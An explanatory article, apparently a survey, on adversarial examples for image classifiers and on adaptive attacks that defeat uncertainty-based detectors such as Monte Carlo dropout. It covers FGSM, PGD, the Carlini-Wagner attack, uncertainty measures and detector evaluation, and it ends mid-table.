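# Adaptive Attacks on Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Examples

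## What are adversarial examples, and how is a model's uncertainty measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. Early attempts to make models answer such inputs correctly mostly failed, and some researchers tried instead to detect the altered inputs and decline to answer them. One family of detectors relies on the model's own uncertainty. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed rejecting images for which a network's answers vary too much when parts of the network are randomly switched off. They hypothesized that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images the network learned from. However, an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that the model gets wrong with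 low uncertainty. An attack designed to beat a known defense is called an adaptive attack, and adaptive attacks have usually worked against detectors of this kind.

### Classifiers and distortion

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and two collections of images recur in it. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. A classifier takes the pixel values $x$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

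$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People usually read these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. The numbers depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. Anyone who can raise one logit far enough above the rest can therefore produce almost any confidence.

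Researchers measure how small an alteration is by its distortion, the size of the difference between the original $x$ and the altered $x'$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of that difference, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The two norms can rank the same alterations differently. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.1 but an L2 distortion of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both. Carlini and Wagner (2016) noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, but they still used these norms, as nearly all researchers have.

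### Making an adversarial example

Attackers find the alteration using gradients, which are also used to train the model. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to adjust them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

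The quickest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With $J$ for the loss and $y$ for the right class, it is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Their explanation for why this works was that networks behave almost linearly. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

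A single step trusts the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\Big\}$$

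They named this the basic iterative method (BIM). In their experiments, each step changed a pixel by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and they used 20 steps for a limit of 16.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes BIM. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest point inside whatever limit applies; under an L-infinity limit, this is the same as the clipping in BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also started the search from random points inside the limit and restarted it many times. They ran 100,000 restarts on each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns the loss they maximized, but an attacker can use PGD on any quantity with a usable gradient,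 including one that contains a detector's score.

FGSM and PGD fix the distortion and look for the largest loss. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around: choose a wrong class $t$ and look for the smallest distortion that produces it. (Aiming at a particular wrong class makes an attack targeted; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.) Their L2 attack minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

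The left-hand term is the squared distortion. The loss $\ell$ compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the target's logit is lower, negative when it is higher, and stops falling once the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$. Beyond that point, making the error more confident no longer reduces the loss, so the search can lower the objective only by reducing the distortion.

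So $\kappa$ sets how confident the mistake will be. At $\kappa = 0$ the target class is only just the most probable. At $\kappa = 10$ its probability is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times that of any other class. Confident mistakes also transfer better, so an example made for one network more often fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that the share of examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100% as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a library of attacks and defenses, writes the loss slightly differently, adding $\kappa$ inside the maximum and using 0 as the floor. This shifts the loss by a constant and leaves the search unchanged, but the loss is then zero exactly when the target leads by at least $\kappa$. For an untargeted attack, the library's loss is zero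 when some wrong class leads the right one by at least $\kappa$.

The weight $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays near the original image and the label never changes. If it is too large, the search reaches the wrong class but distorts the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. When comparing possible losses, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

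Their choice of logits over probabilities matters because softmax flattens out when the network is confident. A loss built on probabilities therefore has almost no slope near the original image and a steep one near the decision boundary. For one such loss, they measured average gradients of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single $c$ suits both. The usual measures of uncertainty are also functions of probabilities, so an attacker who simply adds one of them to the loss can run into the same difficulty, and the failed attack may then look like a successful defense. With logits, the L2 attack succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet collection.

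### Where a set of predictions comes from

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_i F(x)_i$, which needs only the ordinary output of one network. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used low values to flag both mistakes and inputs unlike the training data, but warned that the score is misleading as a measure of confidence when taken in isolation. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general baseline that is hard to beat. The score is a weak signal against deliberate attacks, as the 97.6% confidence of the fooled MNIST network suggests.

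Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explained why a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. Training produces one function that fits the data. Far from the data, this function extrapolates, often to extreme logits, which softmax turns into probabilities near 1. Many other functions fit the data about as well but extrapolate differently. If we could compute all their predictions for a new input, the disagreement among them would show how little the training data determines the prediction.

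A Bayesian neural network does this by putting a probability distribution over the weights $\omega$. It starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$ that favors weights consistent with the training data $D$. Each setting of the weights defines a network, and the prediction for a new input is the average of these networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so people draw $T$ networks and collect a vector of class probabilities from each.

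Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the networks by moving through the space of weights in a long chain of steps. As the chain grows longer, the distribution of the samples approaches the true posterior. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) call it the "gold standard" in *Attacking Bayes*, but note that in practice it is limited to models with a few hundred thousand parameters.

Variational inference gives up exactness for speed. It picks a family of simpler distributions $q$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, by maximizing

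$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)$$

The expectation rewards weights that explain the training data. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $q$ differs from the prior $p(\omega)$ and penalizes the difference. Sampling weights from the optimized $q$ is easy, but optimization cannot reach the true posterior if it is outside the chosen family.

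Monte Carlo dropout is a particularly practical way to estimate uncertainty because it works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout. Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it switches off each unit in certain layers with some probability, often one half. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and treated the runs as draws from an approximate posterior. They showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions directly.

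The number of runs seems to matter little. Feinman and colleagues used 50. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the number made little difference to the detector above 20, and used 30. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant change with 50 or 500. The method is still in use, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) applies it with 100 runs and a dropout rate of 0.5.

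An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a non-Bayesian alternative that doesn't require a posterior, though it does require training the network several times. The same formulas apply to the predictions whichever method produced them.

### Measuring the spread

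Write $p_1, \dots, p_T$ for the vectors of class probabilities and $\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ for their average. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. The predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average predicted distribution $\bar p$.

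Predictive entropy can be high for two quite different reasons. The networks may disagree with one another, or they may all agree that the input is ambiguous, as with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. Disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Ambiguity in the input itself is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. The mutual information between the label and the weights separates the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions, known as the expected entropy:

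$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Since entropies are never negative, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal (2018) observed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that this matters to an attacker, because an input on which the average prediction is nearly certain must also have low mutual information.

Dropout variance skips entropies and adds up the variance of each class probability over the runs:

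$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p_t\|_2^2 - \|\bar p\|_2^2$$

Carlini and Wagner sum over the classes, whereas Feinman and colleagues and Smith and Gal take the mean, which divides the value by the number of classes. A threshold copied between papers that differ in this way has to be rescaled by the same factor.

Two dropout runs and two classes are enough to see how the measures behave.

| The two runs | Average | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Dropout variance |
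|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.245 |
| (0.97, 0.03) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| (0.55, 0.45) both times | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |

When the runs contradict each other, the probability of class one is 0.9 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. Both values lie 0.35 from their average of 0.55, so the variance is $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. Class two has the same variance, so the sum is 0.245. When the runs give (0.97, 0.03) and (0.99, 0.01), each value lies 0.01 from its average and the sum is 0.0002. A detector that rejects anything above 0.02, a threshold Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST, would reject the first input and accept the second. The low variance doesn't show that class one is correct, though. If the true class is two, the detector has accepted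 a mistake on which both runs agree, which is what an adaptive attacker wants to produce.

The ambiguous input in the bottom row has the same predictive entropy as the contradictory one, but its variance and mutual information are zero. An entropy detector would therefore reject it, while a variance detector would accept it. Smith and Gal showed that variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, and argued that this explains why variance had worked as a detection score. In the table, the two are close when the runs disagree strongly (0.245 and 0.275), but mutual information is about thirteen times larger in the confident case because it is more sensitive to small changes in probabilities near zero.

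### Scoring a detector

An uncertainty detector rejects an input when the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it rejects. Lowering $\tau$ can raise both rates but never lowers either, so either rate means little without the other. Accuracy alone is also inadequate. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful, if it never rejects natural images, or useless. They tested a different type of detector, a second network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. The best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 but rejected 28% of natural images, error rates too high for most applications.

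False alarms matter a lot because attacks are presumably rare. If 100 inputs in a million are adversarial, a detector with a 1% false positive rate rejects about 10,000 natural inputs and catches at most 100 attacks.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Many papers report only the area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen natural input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still be useless. For example, if a tenth of natural images score above every adversarial example and the rest score below them all, the ROC-AUC is 0.9, but any threshold strict enough to keep false positives at 1% catches no attacks. Carlini and Wagner therefore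 advise reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

An attack on a classifier protected by a detector succeeds only if the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector accepts it. With PGD, researchers usually fix the distortion and report the success rate. Carlini and Wagner's attack nearly always succeeds eventually, so the average distortion it needed is more informative. A defense that doubles that distortion makes the attacker's task harder, even if the attack still works every time.

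### What the attacker knows

All these numbers depend on who is attacking. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. To simulate one, researchers attack the unprotected classifier and then check how many of the resulting examples the detector catches. This is the easiest test for a detector to pass, so a detector that fails it can be rejected without trying stronger attacks.

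A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector, its parameters and its threshold, and searches for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. Dropout makes this slightly harder because the detector switches off different units on every run, and even this attacker cannot know which ones. The attacker can get around this by averaging over many random networks during the search.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its trained parameters nor the exact training data. They train a substitute on similar data, attack it with full knowledge of it, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the real system. Carlini and Wagner consider this test worth running only when the detector stops a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, but fails against a perfect-knowledge one. Partial knowledge is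 unnecessary if the zero-knowledge attack already succeeds, and will not help if even full knowledge does not.

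## Why was uncertainty expected to reveal adversarial examples?

Almost none of the possible 28-by-28 greyscale images look like handwritten digits. The ones that do differ in fairly few ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop. Many researchers therefore picture them as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the 784-dimensional space of all images. Training images lie on this surface, as do the natural inputs that a classifier receives later, and the network is extrapolating when it classifies an image anywhere else.

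Feinman and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Earlier work had shown that moving an image carefully along the manifold can change what it depicts. An adversarial change leaves the image's true class the same, so they reasoned that it must push the image off the manifold. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because a 7 with a slightly thicker stroke is still a 7 and still on the manifold, yet a network could misclassify it. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that the idea was an assumption.

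If the assumption holds, distance from the manifold should reveal an attack. Smith and Gal explained that measuring this distance directly is unattractive because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models that assign a probability to a whole image are hard to scale up. A Bayesian classifier seemed to offer an alternative, because the disagreement among its sampled networks should, in theory, grow with distance from the data.

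The argument assumes that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that the model's measured uncertainty rises there. Either assumption can fail on its own. An adversarial example on the manifold could resemble the training data closely enough that the model gives a confident wrong answer. The model could also be confidently wrong about an example far from the manifold if all the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way.

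### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Nobody can check this exactly for photographs, because the manifold of natural images has no known formula. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial problem where the manifold is known. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

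They then attacked the classifier with PGD, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that it stayed on the manifold and its correct label did not change. The attack still found misclassified points. On the inner sphere, the nearest one was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain this. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ from a random point on the sphere to the nearest mistake is at most roughly

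$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10, whichever model made the errors. Adversarial examples in this problem don't need to leave the manifold at all. It is a toy problem, though, and the attack found no mistakes when they trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions.

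For images, the evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold is mixed. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) recounts an experiment that approximated the manifold with a generative model and found that most adversarial examples were off it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists other studies that reached the same conclusion from geometric arguments and small datasets. But the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found the evidence for this hypothesis lacking. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed on an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

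These findings are compatible. Ordinary attacks may usually leave the manifold because their objective doesn't keep them on it, but an attacker who wants to stay on it often can. That ability matters more for a security measure than the usual behavior of ordinary attacks.

### Does uncertainty rise on altered digits?

The early experiments mostly tested the other premise, and on MNIST they seemed to confirm it. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) mainly proposed a new way to train dropout networks. Ordinary variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty because it penalizes the approximation for covering weights that the true posterior rules out, but not for missing weights that the true posterior allows. Li and Gal replaced the KL divergence with alpha-divergences, which reduce this bias, and used adversarial images to test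 how the resulting uncertainty behaved far from the data.

Li and Gal used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and computed predictive entropy from 10 dropout runs. A single-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.5 caused mistakes in both the dropout networks and an ordinary network. The ordinary network was very confident in its wrong answers, even at a change of 0.2, when the example digit still looked like a 7. The dropout networks' entropy was high, and they reported that it kept rising as the change grew.

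They also pushed other digits toward the class "0" in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When the networks did become confident, the images also looked like zeros to a person, so classifying them as "0" was hardly a mistake.

Li and Gal plotted accuracy and entropy but did not set a threshold or report a detection rate. Their attack counts as zero-knowledge here because, although it used the network's gradients, its objective contained only class probabilities and no term to keep entropy low. They called their results initial and warned that attacks that minimize distortion can keep an image near the manifold. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which minimizes distortion, had already been published.

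*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared Monte Carlo dropout with three other approximations to the posterior. Bayes by Backprop gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Variational Matrix Gaussian also models correlations between weights. Probabilistic Backpropagation builds its approximation by incorporating the training data piece by piece. The researchers measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common answer. If 70 of 100 networks answer "7", the variation ratio is 0.3.

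They adapted FGSM to these models by attacking the average prediction of 100 sampled networks. With $p_t(y)$ for the probability that network $t$ gives the right class, the gradient works out as

$$\nabla_x J(\bar p, y) = \frac{\sum_t p_t(y)\, \nabla_x J(p_t, y)}{\sum_t p_t(y)}$$

This is a weighted average of the individual gradients, in which the networks that still favor the right class get the most weight. All four models lost accuracy quickly, and their uncertainty rose as the attack grew stronger. It also rose on examples that Rawat and colleagues made for a separate network and transferred to these models. The attacker did not try to lower the uncertainty in either case, so neither attack took the detector into account, although one had full access to the classifier.

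However, random noise in the study raised uncertainty in much the same way as the attacks did. Rawat and colleagues took this as a sign that the models treat adversarial examples as moving away from the data, but it also means that a detector might reject harmless noisy images. In the comparison where the effects of noise and attacks looked most alike, the attack could change each pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey. Probabilistic Backpropagation was also confident about random images whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST, and Monte Carlo dropout confidently assigned classes to one kind of these images. Such images are certainly off the manifold, so the expected link between distance and uncertainty failed for them.

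How far uncertainty rises also depends on the approximation. In *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) trained one network to generate random weights for another. Under FGSM, their measures of epistemic uncertainty rose strongly for the generated networks but not for dropout. Their attack also targeted only the classifier. They interpreted the earlier experiments, including Li and Gal's, as showing that uncertainty rises and then falls as the alteration grows, although Li and Gal had described a continuing increase.

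### A detector with two scores

Feinman and colleagues went further and built a working detector. They distinguished three places where an off-manifold example might lie. It might be far from the region occupied by the class the model assigns it, close to both that region and the decision boundary, or close to the region but far from the boundary, in a "pocket" where they expected detection to be very difficult.

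Dropout variance was meant to catch examples in places where the network is unsure. To catch examples far from the region of their supposed class, they added a density score:

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the class the network predicts, $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, and $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution decreases with distance. The density is low when the input's activations don't resemble those of any training image in the predicted class.

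Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which they trained on labeled examples from the same kinds of attack they later tested it on. They used FGSM, two versions of BIM, one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a few influential pixels at a time. They altered only images that the network had classified correctly. For each adversarial example, they also made a noisy image with the same amount of random change, and they counted both noisy and natural images as harmless. A detector that reacted to any disturbance would therefore have scored badly.

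Across all the attacks, the detector that combined uncertainty and density scores reached a ROC-AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It did better than either score alone. The test conditions were unusually favorable to the defender, who had trained the detector on the attacker's methods, while the zero-knowledge attacker targeted only the classifier.

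### The exception in the results

Before testing the detector, Feinman and colleagues checked how often each score moved in the expected direction. The table shows these results alongside the combined detector's ROC-AUC for each attack on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | More uncertain than the original, MNIST | More uncertain than the original, CIFAR-10 | Lower density than the original, CIFAR-10 | Combined ROC-AUC, CIFAR-10 |
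|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| BIM, continuing past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The two versions of BIM differ only in when they stop. One stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while the other runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of the examples from the version that stopped early had higher uncertainty than the original images, compared with only 4.0% from the version that kept going. In discussing these results, Feinman and colleagues wrote that uncertainty generally increases, and did not mention the exception.

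The exception is serious because the longer attack moved the images further, with an average L2 distortion of 2.14, against 0.48 for the version that stopped at the boundary. If uncertainty measured distance from the data, it should have risen. Feinman and colleagues' density score did move in the expected direction for 98.8% of these images, indicating that they were off the manifold, but the network was more certain about them than about the natural images.

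*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) gives the likely reason, which is that dropping half the units is no longer enough to change the prediction much so far past the boundary. In a made-up example with two classes and two dropout runs, suppose the wrong class's logit leads by 1 on average, and dropout moves the lead up or down by 2. The two runs then have leads of 3 and −1, the wrong class gets probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, and the dropout variance is 0.23. Now suppose the attack continues until the average lead is 20. Dropout may well move the lead by more than before, say by 10 in each direction, but both runs still give the wrong class a probability above 0.9999, and the dropout variance is about a billionth.

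Dropout variance rises strongly as an input gets closer to a decision boundary. Many attacks produce examples near a boundary, either because they stop at the first misclassification or because they minimize distortion, so those examples look uncertain. An attacker can move examples away from the boundary by running the attack for longer, even without knowing that a detector exists.

The combined detector still did so well on the longer attack partly because density alone separated most of those examples from their originals. The logistic regression could also give uncertainty a weight of either sign, so it could learn from training examples of this attack to treat unusually low uncertainty as evidence of an attack.

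A later experiment shows how much it matters whether an attack raises or lowers uncertainty. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a logistic regression with uncertainty as its only input detected the longer BIM attack on CIFAR-10 with a ROC-AUC of 97.32% when trained on examples from that attack, but only 2.65% when trained on single-step examples. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the two detectors had ranked the images in opposite orders. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell whether to reject images with high uncertainty or low uncertainty.

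Rejecting inputs with either unusually high or unusually low uncertainty would not solve the problem. If an example is unusually uncertain at the decision boundary and unusually certain far beyond it, its uncertainty must be ordinary somewhere in between, and the attacker can stop there.

Density is not a dependable backup either. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the adversarial examples from their L2 attack on CIFAR-10 had a *higher* density than the original image. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found a related weakness in another geometric score. This score uses the distances to an input's nearest neighbors to estimate how many dimensions the data around it have. On CIFAR-10, the score's detection rate against Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 89% to 43% as the confidence margin $\kappa$ rose from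 0 to 20, even though they trained the detector on the same attack with the same margin each time.

### Larger images and later variants

Smith and Gal thought the choice of uncertainty measure was part of the problem. They made two kinds of halfway image from pairs of MNIST digits of different classes. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits and gives an image unlike any in the training data. Averaging the codes that an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) assigns to the digits gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds. Mutual information rose mainly for the superimposed digits, which is how a proxy for distance from the manifold should behave.

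They also mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across the autoencoder's codes and found "holes", regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network was confident. They suggested that attackers could exploit these, and that combining several separately trained dropout networks would remove some of them.

Smith and Gal's larger test used photographs of cats and dogs and a ResNet, a deep image classifier, with dropout applied only near the output. They made 20 dropout runs per image and attacked the network with FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method, a version of BIM that keeps some of its direction from one step to the next. They reported ROC-AUCs for mutual information from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.73, which is still modest. Later researchers corrected this evaluation.

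Predictive entropy did far worse, with ROC-AUCs of about 0.05 to 0.07 against the two iterative attacks. The network was therefore nearly always *more* certain about the adversarial images than about the harmless ones, much as in Feinman and colleagues' exception. Smith and Gal had already given the reason, which is that raising the probability of a wrong class also lowers entropy. This happened even though their attackers, who had access to the dropout network, did not target the detector.

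Smith and Gal said that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, though they did not present dropout as a convincing defense. Their own results on images of cats and dogs suggest the opposite. With the tighter of two limits on distortion, BIM changed the network's answer on 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. They attributed dropout's weakness as a defense to its crude approximation of the posterior, and expected better uncertainty estimates to make models harder to fool.

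Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, started from the same two premises but changed how the detector drops units. For each input, they chose each unit's probability of being kept to minimize the variance of the output, and rejected the input if the uncertainty was still too high. They expected this to lower uncertainty more on natural images than on adversarial ones, which would reduce false alarms. Against a mixture of attacks on CIFAR-10, the method raised the ROC-AUC from 71.7% with ordinary dropout to 76.0%, though it did slightly worse than ordinary dropout against BIM.

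Most of their tests again assumed an attacker unaware of the detector. In one test, the attacker knew about it and tried to increase the classification error while reducing the variance. Adding the variance to the objective made the attack fool the classifier less often, and detection got only slightly worse for some versions of the detector and slightly better for others. But this attack took a single step, using the gradient at the original image. The network is usually stable there, so the gradient gives little information about how the variance will behave once the image has reached another class. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had broken Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector with an attack that took many steps.

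## How was dropout uncertainty first defeated?

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. They used their own L2 attack, aimed each time at a particular wrong class, and measured how much distortion it needed with and without each defense. The attack that finally beat dropout searches for a single image that many copies of the network, each with different units randomly dropped, all misclassify by a clear margin. It does not include any measure of uncertainty.

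### Attackers unaware of the detector

The detector did well at first. With a variance threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made on MNIST with FGSM and JSMA, and it rejected fewer than 1% of natural digits. Because both attacks are weak, Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, making examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, still without using any knowledge of the detector. The detector caught 75% of these examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

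These results were good by the standards of the study, in which six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. Such an attacker could get one in four MNIST examples past this detector, but only one in twenty CIFAR-10 examples. The detector was therefore worth testing against a perfect-knowledge attacker.

### "Adversarial" as an extra class

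Carlini and Wagner first reused a method that had evaded a different detector, a second neural network trained to recognize adversarial images. They had merged the classifier and that detector into one classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, then run their usual attack on it. On MNIST, this succeeded every time and raised the average distortion only from 2.05 to 2.31.

For the dropout detector, with $N$ ordinary classes, variance $U(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the combined function $G$ left the logits of the ordinary classes as they were. With $M(x)$ for the largest of those logits, the extra class got the score

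$$G(x)_{N+1} = M(x)\,\big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)$$

If the variance is above the threshold, the bracket is greater than 1, and the extra class scores higher than every ordinary class, provided the largest logit is positive. If the variance is below the threshold, the bracket is less than 1, and the ordinary class with the largest logit scores highest. So if $G$ assigns an image to the attacker's target class, the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector accepts it.

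The function describes the attacker's goal correctly, but gradient descent on it rarely found an example that worked. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the scale of the gradient, because the best value of the constant $c$ is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the loss's gradient. The second-network detector had produced a logit, so the combined function was mostly linear and one value of $c$ worked for the whole search. Dropout variance is instead computed from probabilities, and its gradient varies by orders of magnitude.

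For example, suppose there are two classes and two dropout runs, and dropout raises the wrong class's lead (its logit minus the right class's logit) by 10 in one run and lowers it by 10 in the other. The slope in the table is the change in variance when the average lead rises by one unit.

| Average lead of the wrong class | Lead in each run | Probability of the wrong class in each run | Dropout variance | Slope |
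|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 and −8 | 0.99999 and 0.0003 | 0.4997 | −0.0003 |
| 6 | 16 and −4 | 1.000 and 0.018 | 0.482 | −0.017 |
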